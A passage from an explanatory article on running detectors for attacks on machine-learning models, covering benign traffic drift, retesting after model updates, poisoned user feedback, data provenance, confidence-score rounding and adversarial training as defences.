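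A new phone camera or a new group of customers can change ordinary inputs enough to cause false alarms. This drift in benign traffic especially affects anomaly detectors, because they flag departures from the old traffic. The operator can track the share of inputs flagged each week. If it jumps from 1% to 3%, for example, someone should inspect a sample of the flagged inputs before resetting the threshold, because the cause could be an attack.

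**Updates to the target model.** A detector needs retesting after an update to the target model, even if it doesn't use that model's activations. Krakover and colleagues' detector never uses the target model, yet its AUC on Carlini–Wagner attacks varied widely between target models. The same attack changes an image differently depending on the model it targets.

**Poisoned feedback.** Many services learn from users' corrections, and an attacker can supply false ones. Paudice and colleagues describe attackers who filled spam with words typical of legitimate email, so that the retrained filter blocked far more legitimate messages. Attackers could also report blocked attacks as false alarms until the detector learned to accept them. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so their good results with self-labelling don't cover this case.

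To limit the damage, the operator can cap how many training examples each account contributes and have a person check labels that contradict the current detector. The operator should also keep a fixed test set that includes old attack families, run every new version of the detector on it before release, and store the previous version in case the new one fails.

### What detection cannot replace

Some attacks, such as label flips, leave the detector little or nothing to inspect. Data provenance records, which show where each sample came from and who has changed it, still help in these cases. They let the owner reject data from unknown sources and remove everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious.

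Limiting confidence scores, for example by rounding them, reduces what an inversion attacker can learn from each query, whether or not a detector notices the queries. Label-only attacks get around these limits, but they may need many queries, which gives a detector more evidence to examine. Neither limiting scores nor monitoring queries helps once the attacker has a copy of the model.

A more robust target model reduces the harm from attacks the detector misses. Developers can train the target model on correctly labeled adversarial images, so that small changes to an image are less likely to alter the model's answer. An attacker then has to make larger changes, which are usually easier to detect.
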